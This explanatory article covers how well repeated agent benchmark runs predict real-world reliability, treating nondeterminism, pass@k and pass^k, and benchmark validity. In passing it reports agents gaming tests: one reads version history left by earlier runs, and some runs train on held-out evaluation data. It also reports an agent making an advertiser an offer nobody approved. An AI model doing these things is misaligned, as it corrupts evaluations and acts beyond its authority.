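# Agent benchmark validity: how well repeated runs of a task suite predict reliability in real use

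## What does an agent benchmark score claim to tell us?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. An agent benchmark tests agents on a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite, and measures the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and businesses and private users look at them when choosing one.

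In older tests of language models, the model answered a question and a program compared the answer with a key. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that agents are harder to test because they work over many turns, change the files and databases around them and adapt to what they find, so an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. The tasks have also changed. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) and *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) both started from requests that people had made to working assistants. Because such tasks come from real use, readers may take an agent's score as a forecast of how it will do at home or in the office.

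### From a request to a verdict

In an ordinary office request, someone back from a work trip asks an assistant to compare a folder of receipts with a spreadsheet of the company's payments and list every line where the two disagree.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software that lets the model read files, call tools and take actions. It first sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as one to list the contents of the receipts folder. The harness carries out the call and sends back the file names, and the model returns the next call. The agent repeats this loop to open each receipt, turn scanned images into text, read the spreadsheet, compare dates and amounts, and write a file of discrepancies. The loop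 stops when the model gives a final answer or when it reaches a limit on steps or time.

A score therefore applies to a configuration, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings, such as how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Anthropic's engineers write that when they evaluate "an agent" they are evaluating the harness and the model together. Koc and colleagues make a similar point about buyers, since anyone who picks an assistant to check a bill or plan a trip is picking both a model and a harness.

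To turn the request into a benchmark task, an author has to freeze the starting materials and define success in advance. *Skill2Env* (2026), a paper on generating task environments for agents, contains a business version of the receipts job. The agent starts with ten files in six formats, including a contract and annex with rates, travel rules and tax terms; two invoices with seven billed rows in total; scanned taxi and rail receipts; and a payment ledger in a spreadsheet. The files also include a similar-looking invoice from outside the 2024 engagement and a notice of a rate change that took effect only in 2025, either of which could mislead a careless reader. The agent has to produce exactly three files at set locations: a table of line items, a summary and a written account of its findings.

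A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task. Other papers call it an attempt, trial, rollout or trajectory. Every run should start from a clean copy of the files. On some internal tasks, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier runs.

When the run ends, a grader decides whether it passed. The grader can be a program, a person or another language model (an "LLM judge"). For the receipts, a program could compare the agent's list with the discrepancies that the task's author planted, and an LLM judge could check whether the written explanation fits the evidence. The grade usually depends on the state in which the agent left the files, regardless of its closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

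*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work from XLANG Lab and collaborators, documents one such run in full. The user wants to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk. Over 493 steps, the agent reads the reimbursement policy, finds the receipts in an email inbox, checks the amounts against bank records, looks up the employee number in an earlier claim, assembles three supporting documents and submits the form. It also has to pick out the total on an accommodation receipt that first lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes. The grader then compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them. The agent submitted the claim, but with minor discrepancies in the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments, so the run earned 0.76 of the available credit. The benchmark's main measure counts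 only complete tasks, so this run is scored as a failure even though a user might call the task nearly done.

A suite's score combines the verdicts from all its runs. If a configuration attempts each of 50 tasks three times and 90 of the 150 runs pass, the pass rate is 60%.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

Strictly, that 60% describes only 150 past runs, but readers take it to stand for something more general. It could stand for any of three things, which can differ a good deal.

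The narrowest reading of the score is the configuration's pass rate on these fifty tasks, meaning how often it would succeed if someone ran them over and over. An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so 90 passes in 150 attempts is only an estimate of this rate.

A wider quantity is the pass rate on the task population, meaning all the tasks that users would bring and of which the suite is supposedly a sample. For the receipts suite, that population includes receipts in other languages, photographs taken in bad light and spreadsheets with hidden columns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two quantities separately. According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed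 set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators often just average all the question scores and may not make clear which of the two they are trying to measure.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a population of two tasks. Users bring the first task 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it 20% of the time. They bring the second task 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it 80% of the time. The pass rate on the population is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark that contains each task once and weights them equally would give 0.5, even if its runs and grader were faultless, because its mix of tasks differs from the users' mix.

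Users want to know how often the agent succeeds with real people in real work. Even a perfect sample of requests would not supply this figure, because much else changes after release. The company may put the model into a newer harness, or connect it to an accounting system that times out. The traveller may forget to mention that one receipt is in dollars and then correct the agent halfway through. The traveller, rather than a grader, also decides whether the list is good enough, and may accept a wrong one without noticing. Conversely, a benchmark can fail an agent for a result that is better for the user. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because the model had found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result.

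Anthropic's guide warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and recommends that teams also monitor live use. The guide also notes that live use has no known right answers to grade against. Reliability in real use therefore matters most to users but is also the hardest to observe. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a NIST draft on AI evaluation, refers to a growing body of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark performance and their results in deployment.

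### Repeatable, valid, predictive

Psychologists faced this problem long ago, when they built tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to agents.

Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row for a person who weighs 74 is repeatable but wrong, and taking more readings won't correct the error. An agent benchmark can have the same problem. Suppose the grader for the receipts task checks only that the file of discrepancies exists and has the right columns. An agent that fills the file with invented amounts will pass every time. Koc and colleagues point out that repeatability reflects the scoring procedure as well as the agent's behaviour, so a steady score doesn't prove that the agent is dependable.

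Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a pupil who reads poorly will do badly on a mathematics test made up of long word problems, however good their arithmetic is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems for language models. Its creators attribute GSM8K's difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would like to know how much each contributes. The receipts suite would have a similar flaw if most runs failed because the agent gave an output file the wrong name. The score would then mostly measure attention to file names, but readers would take it as a measure of bookkeeping skill.

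Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept put the models in a similar order. BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ordered the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, so it may be measuring reasoning. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The study left out multi-turn tasks to save computation, so although it shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading, it is not direct evidence about agent benchmarks.

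A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with later results in real use. A driving test has it if people who do well go on to have fewer accidents than people who barely pass. Checking this requires following the drivers after the test, because studying the test alone can't show it. For agents, it requires comparing benchmark scores with records of deployed work.

A benchmark can rank two agents correctly and still badly misstate how often either will succeed, just as a scale that reads four kilograms low still puts people in the right order by weight. The ranking may be enough for choosing between two products, but someone deciding whether to let an agent file expense claims unchecked needs an accurate success rate.

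### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues also examined the field as a whole in a systematic review that appeared in November 2025. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the reviewers recorded the definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, the source of the tasks, how the tasks were selected and scored, and the evidence given for the article's claims.

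Some of the answers relate directly to the three quantities. Judging a pass rate on the tasks themselves requires some idea of its uncertainty, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Defining the space of possible tasks and sampling from it at random helps support claims about a population, and 17.1% did this for at least part of their material. For real use, 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity.

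The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and it misses those that companies release without peer review. Its categories also required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages are therefore approximate, but even if the 16.0% figure is off by a wide margin, most benchmark makers still compared models without testing whether chance could explain the differences.

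The missing uncertainty estimates look like the easiest of these gaps to close, since that mostly takes more runs and some arithmetic. Milletarì and Kundu partly answer which of the three quantities more runs improve. Enough independent runs can make the uncertainty about the pass rate on a fixed suite as small as needed. But they don't establish how the agent would do on tasks outside the suite, and they can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. How well they predict the agent's performance for the traveller with the receipts depends on how closely the benchmark matches the conditions in which the agent will work.

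## Why does the same agent pass a task once and fail it the next time?

Suppose the traveller gives the assistant the same receipts and spreadsheet on Monday and Tuesday. The model, harness and settings have not changed, but the assistant lists every discrepancy on Monday and misses one on Tuesday. The two runs can start to differ by a single word, and the difference then grows through the loop of tool calls.

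### How one word changes an outcome

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most probable token. If "search" has a probability of 45% and "check" has 40%, two runs will often continue with different words. The model computes the next token from the text so far, including the word just chosen, so the two runs then have different inputs.

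At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, identical inputs often give different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference like this can change which one the software picks.

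*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test in which a graphics processor multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and gets exactly the same answer each time. The company traces the variation between runs to the way servers handle requests, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and a change in batch size can make the software add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how many others are using the service at that moment.

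*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test that changed only the batch, keeping the prompt, the model (Qwen3-8B) and greedy decoding fixed. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58 from what the model had written when it ran the prompt alone. Three other batches gave the original output, so changing the batch only sometimes changes the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that more precise, 32-bit arithmetic almost removed the variation in accuracy. However, people who use a model through a company's servers usually can't choose its arithmetic.

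*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of the same task from their first difference to their results. The task was to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Both runs used the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run began by searching a single file whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run edited the right file but failed because it inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second run looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

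The different results in this case can be traced back to token 94, but that doesn't prove that the token caused them. Rounding could have split the runs again later, and an agent that began with the narrow search might still have put the method in the right place. Testing the cause would require restarting the agent many times from each side of the split and comparing the pass rates.

Such early splits are normal. With the model DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, compared with tokens 9 and 32 for Qwen3-32B. Temperature 0 thus delays the split by a sentence or two in runs of thousands of tokens.

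Many splits between runs do no harm, because two phrasings can lead to the same command. A split matters when one phrasing leads to a mistake that later steps build on. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work in business software, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer in an accounting program. The agent also filled in the contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong customer. The check for the customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake. Six of the nine models tested failed to create the company customer, so this failure was common and not just bad luck in one run, but a mistake that occurs only sometimes would affect later steps in the same way.

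Shi and colleagues also show how small risks of failure compound over a long task. If an agent passes each of 12 independent checkpoints 95% of the time, it passes all 12 only 54% of the time. Anyone who saw only the final results would think success was a coin toss, even though the agent rarely fails any given checkpoint.

The environment can vary too. Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and its timing as further sources of randomness, which would remain even if the model always wrote the same text.

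### How far the scores move

To measure the effect on a whole benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check whether it succeeded. They tested three models with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each model-harness pair at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made twelve configurations. They ran each configuration through the suite ten times, for 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls in all.

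The table gives the mean pass rate over the ten sweeps, where a sweep is one run of every task. The standard deviation, in brackets, is roughly how many percentage points a single sweep's pass rate typically differs from the mean.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
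| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest sweep scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 scored 19.8% in its worst sweep and 25.2% in its best, and a developer who ran the suite once could have reported either score. An improvement of two or three points from a single sweep may therefore be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine sweeps of each agent.

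Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more consistent. Standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none of the six pairs had a lower standard deviation than at the recommended temperature. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the small increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass rate by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

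All three were open-weight models from 2025. Today's best models are far stronger, but their results still vary from run to run. *CoworkerBench* (November 2026) tests agents on everyday office work among simulated colleagues. Its best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at the "max" setting, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it passed some runs and failed others on 32 (34.0%). On half of those 32 tasks, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run. In one case, it made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

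Models also differ in how much their overall scores vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on changing web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for the closed models. Claude Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, although three repeats are too few to estimate these figures precisely. Grading may also cause some of the variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, variation from regrading the same submissions accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, with a very wide margin of error.

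### Which tasks change their result

An agent's score varies between sweeps because of the tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Tasks it always passes or always fails add no variation. If the agent's chance of passing task i is pᵢ, that task adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of tasks passed, and this term is largest when pᵢ is one half. With N tasks and independent runs, the standard deviation of a sweep's score, measured as the fraction of tasks passed, is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N.

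If Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a 63.5% chance of passing each of the 500 tasks, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points across sweeps. The observed figure was 1.1, so many tasks must be close to certain passes or certain failures. Across five sweeps picked at random from the ten, on average 49.1% of tasks passed every time, 23.8% failed every time, and 27.1% had mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, the mixed share was 37.4%.

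Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, studied the same question using a suite for coding assistants. Each of its 16 scenarios has two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, which makes 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1 five times, choosing a mid-range model because it was inconsistent enough to show variation. It passed the formal checks every time on 15 points, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on 16. Those 16 are half the suite, though the paper calls them "a small set of unstable points". The overall quality index, which combines the formal checks with scores from LLM judges, varied little despite these mixed results, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94.

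Many of these failures look like lapses rather than missing skills. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave 12 models 73 aircraft emergency tasks, three times each, and 30.6% of the model–task pairs had mixed results. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model often carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs. This was true of more than half of the omitted steps for ten of the twelve models, and the highest share was 89.2%.

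Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured the concentration more directly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Scripts score each run, and the score counts as a pass, a partial success or a failure. On 22 unstable tasks, the result changed between these categories from run to run. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its runs, compared with 0.350 for the unstable tasks. Variation between runs of the same task made up about 22% of the total variance, and the rest came from some tasks being harder for the agent than others. Grading the same output five times gave the same verdict on every task, so the scripts did not cause the variation between runs.

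Five runs are too few to be certain which tasks are stable. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and the task will then look stable even though the agent sometimes fails it. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 23, compared with about 13 expected from the earlier results.

The same study also covers newer models, using five public leaderboard runs for each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The share of tasks that a model passed in some runs and failed in others ranged from 27.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.4% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those last two had the same share even though Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in the earliest run of each task and GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 19. A better model becomes reliable at some tasks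 it used to pass only sometimes, but it also starts to pass occasionally at tasks it used to fail every time, so the number of unstable tasks need not fall. These comparisons between models are rough because the leaderboard entries used their own harnesses and settings.

### Why passes get worse and failures get better

Sediqin and colleagues compared one recorded run per task with five new runs, for five configurations on the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. For tasks whose new runs fell into more than one band, the change in score depended on whether the recorded run had passed. If it had, the new scores averaged 0.12 to 0.31 lower, depending on the configuration. If it had failed, they averaged 0.27 to 0.67 higher. Across all tasks, the mean change was +0.03 or less for every configuration.

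An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time without having changed. If it has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it might pass 60 and fail 40 in the first run. In the second, it would pass about 36 of the 60 tasks it passed before and about 24 of the 40 it failed, for a total of about 60 again. It would seem to have become much worse at the first group of tasks and better at the second. This is called regression to the mean. A group chosen for its good results includes some lucky ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt.

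As Sediqin and colleagues point out, if new runs of a task disagree, at least one must score lower than a recorded pass or higher than a recorded failure. The direction of the changes is therefore not an empirical finding.

The average pass rate does not show these changes, because gains and losses cancel out. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two full runs, yet the result changed on about 48 tasks (17.3%). Half of those went from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

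For users, the danger is treating one success as proof that the agent can do a job. Of the 180 passes in the earliest Terminal-Bench runs, 68 were on tasks that the same configuration failed at least once in five attempts. For Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43. An office that tries an assistant once on each of ten jobs and hands over the ones that worked is also selecting for luck, and should expect some of those jobs to go wrong later.

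### One task, fifty-two times

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeatedly gave agents a single task, which was to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent could try 40 experiments in each run. They scored each final program on a million flights that the agent had never seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. They combined three harnesses with two open-weight models and ran each of the six configurations 52 times.

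Every run that kept to the task's data rules improved the program, but the gains varied widely. Across all six configurations, the 5th-percentile run gained about 0.007 and the 95th-percentile run gained about 0.044. The typical configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between its own runs, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst configurations' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared configurations that shared a model, using the average of three runs each, the weaker one had the higher average 28% to 44% of the time.

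Scoring error was about twenty times smaller than this spread, so it can't explain it. Some of the spread seems to come from the approach each run settled on. Within a configuration, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The runs that used little still completed all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computation. This correlation doesn't show that heavier methods caused the higher scores, because a run whose search is already going well may continue with heavier methods. The models also ran on hosted services, whose operators can change the software and routing behind a model's name at any time, so the same settings may not give a user exactly the same system the next day.

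Running a 500-task suite ten times gives a good estimate of the average pass rate across the suite, but only ten pass-or-fail results for each task. If the agent passes a task seven times out of ten, its true chance of passing could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Pass-or-fail results also don't show whether one passing run did much better work than another. Fifty-two scores on a continuous scale show both the usual range of quality and some of the rare results that are unusually good or bad.

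Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, for instance by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. One configuration broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs. At that rate, a set of ten runs would contain no violation more than a third of the time, and a team could easily conclude that the problem didn't exist. A team that kept the highest-scoring program would be likely to pick one that broke the rules. If it rejected those programs first, it could benefit from the variation by running the agent several times, since the median score for the best of three attempts was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt.

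These effect sizes are specific to one task and even to one year of data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the typical standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060. The gap between the best and worst configurations shrank even more, to 0.0021, so the choice of configuration still mattered less than random variation between runs.

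## How is consistency measured when a task is repeated?

Researchers measure consistency by running each task several times and counting the passes on each one, because agents with the same overall pass rate can differ in consistency. An agent that passes 60% of its runs may succeed every time on 60 tasks in a hundred and never on the other 40, or it may have a 60% chance of passing every task. A user would notice the difference. In the first case, a try or two at a task will show whether the agent can do it. In the second, the agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

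### Three measures and the questions they answer

The ordinary pass rate, also called pass@1, suits a user who will give the agent a job once and use whatever comes back. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task passes, which matters to someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs pass, which matters for a recurring job whose results nobody checks, such as a weekly batch of refunds.

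In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) credit the usual formula for pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on language models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench (2024), a customer-service simulation by Yao and colleagues in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Pass@k suits coding because a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k suits customer service, where a customer who asks for a refund gets one answer and the next customer with the same request should get the same one.

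If a task has c passes in n runs, the standard estimates are:

| Measure | Estimate | User's question |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | c / n | Will it work this time? |
| pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | Will at least one of k attempts work? |
| pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | Will it work k times in a row? |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it equals zero when k is larger than n. The suite's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

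Suppose the agent passes runs A, B and C of the receipts task and fails runs D and E, so that c = 3 and n = 5. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of runs. Only one pair, DE, contains no pass, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs (AB, AC and BC) contain two passes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. The same five runs therefore give a pass@1 of 0.6, a pass@2 of 0.9 and a pass^2 of 0.3.

Squaring the observed pass rate, which here gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, overestimates pass^2 on average because it allows a passing run to be paired with itself. If the agent's true chance of passing is 60%, its true pass^2 is 0.36, but squaring the pass rates from many sets of five runs would give an average of about 0.41. Counting only pairs of different runs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, because any two different runs both pass with a probability of 0.36.

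The unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k passes. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task that the agent passed 19 times scores the same as one it never passed. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler calculation, (c/n)ᵏ, for long series of runs. It gives the task with 19 passes a score of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and so distinguishes better between weak models, but it introduces some bias.

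### Why the average pass rate can't supply the answer

If an agent's chance of passing task i is pᵢ, it passes k runs in a row with probability pᵢᵏ, and the suite's pass^k is the average of these powers. That average depends on how the chances differ between tasks. An agent that always passes 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 has a pass^3 and a pass@3 of 60%. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^3 of 0.6³ = 21.6% and a pass@3 of 93.6%. An average pass rate of 60% is consistent with either pair of figures, or with values between them.

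ShellBench contains a real case. Koc and colleagues planned three runs for each combination of task, model, harness and effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its single runs. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the groups of three and all three times in 48.8%. If its chance had been 62.5% in every group, the last two figures would have been 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% and 0.625³ = 24.4%. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must find some tasks far easier than others. (The three figures are also enough for a rough split of the variance into a part between tasks and a part within them.)

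When GPT-6 Astra passed a run, it also passed the other two runs in the group 78% of the time (48.8 divided by 62.5). With equal chances, that figure would have been only 39%. A user who sees one success therefore has more reason to expect another than the equal-chance calculation suggests, though in more than a fifth of cases at least one of the other two runs failed. Across all 94 pairings of model and harness, 42.9% of runs passed, 59.9% of groups had at least one pass, and 26.5% of groups passed all three runs. If every group had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 81.4% and 7.9%.

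Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 75% in one of the tests and that the number "dropped to 49%" when the test was repeated two more times. Both figures describe the same three runs, with 75% being the share of tasks passed at least once and 49% the share passed every time. The word "dropped" is misleading because it implies that later runs passed less often than earlier ones. Neither figure can show that, since both ignore the order of the runs.

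Pass^k is especially sensitive to grading errors, and the LLM judge graded each ShellBench run only once, as Koc notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026). If a judge wrongly failed 5% of good runs at random, a perfect agent would pass all three runs on only 86% of tasks.

### Twenty attempts at the same job

Three runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but an agent that will handle the same request every day needs to be tested over more runs. Li and colleagues at Microsoft built Thinkingbox to test this kind of work. It has 507 tasks from online retail, travel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records with software tools. In one task, a newly promoted employee asks for write access to an administration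 panel. In a failed run, the agent tried to grant the access, got an error because the employee already had read-only access, and never fixed the problem.

A program then compares the final database with the one the task requires. A run fails if a required change is missing or if the agent made an extra one. For 30 of the tasks, an LLM judge also checks the agent's final reply. The team ran each model 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

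According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of single runs but passed only 25.25% of tasks (128 of 507) all twenty times. It passed 91.12% of tasks at least once. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed all twenty runs on about one task in 5,000, so most of the 128 must be tasks it almost never fails. The revised paper also reports results for Claude Opus 5, which had a slightly higher pass rate and a far better record over twenty runs.

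| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 have pass@1 rates less than one point apart, but GPT-6 Astra passed more than three times as many tasks on every run. Kimi-K3 passed almost all tasks at least once, but relatively few every time. GPT-6 Astra also passed more tasks on every run than GPT-5.4, although its pass@1 rate was seven points lower. A buyer who looked only at pass@1 would have ranked GPT-5.4 above GPT-6 Astra, which is the better choice for unattended work.

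The counts in the table are a safer guide than the pass^20 percentages that Li and colleagues publish beside them, which seem to use different calculations. GPT-5.4's 30.62% comes from the simpler calculation that gives partial credit for 19 passes in 20. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 divided by 507, so it seems to include no partial credit.

An agent can fail a run through no fault of its own. Li and colleagues count failed connections and other system errors as failed runs. If such errors hit 1% of runs, a flawless agent would pass all twenty runs only 82% of the time. The simulated user, played by GPT-5.4-mini, also words its replies differently from run to run, so the agent does not get the same input each time. It sometimes makes things up, too. Two LLM judges flagged 10.35% of its replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported or contradictory, compared with 1.71% of its replies to Claude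 Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of such flags, but the simulated user may still account for part of the gap between those two models.

Pass^k also falls as k rises unless every task is a certain pass or a certain failure. GPT-6 Astra's 48.8% over three runs on ShellBench therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 25.25% over twenty runs on Thinkingbox, even if the tasks were the same. The right k depends on the job. Someone who files one expense claim a month might care about k = 12, while an airline's refund desk might care about a k in the thousands. No benchmark can measure a k that large directly.

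### Reliability as more than repeated success

Pass^k scores every failure as zero, whether the agent stops and admits it is stuck or deletes a customer's account. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to capture such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They found four recurring concerns in how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control, and turned these into twelve measures for agents.

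Consistency measures whether repeated runs agree in their results, the actions the agent takes, and the time and money it uses. Robustness measures how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change. To test this, the Princeton team reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with 20% probability. If the agent's pass rate falls from 60% to 54%, its robustness is 54/60, or 0.9. Predictability measures whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each run, the agent rates how likely it is to have succeeded, and the score is one minus the average squared gap between that rating and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules, such as by charging the wrong amount, with how serious the violations are.

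For consistency of results, the team ran each task five times and took the share of passes, p̂. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p̂(1 − p̂), which can't exceed 0.25, the value for an even split. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from one gives

1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five runs pass or all five fail. A task that passes four of its five runs scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

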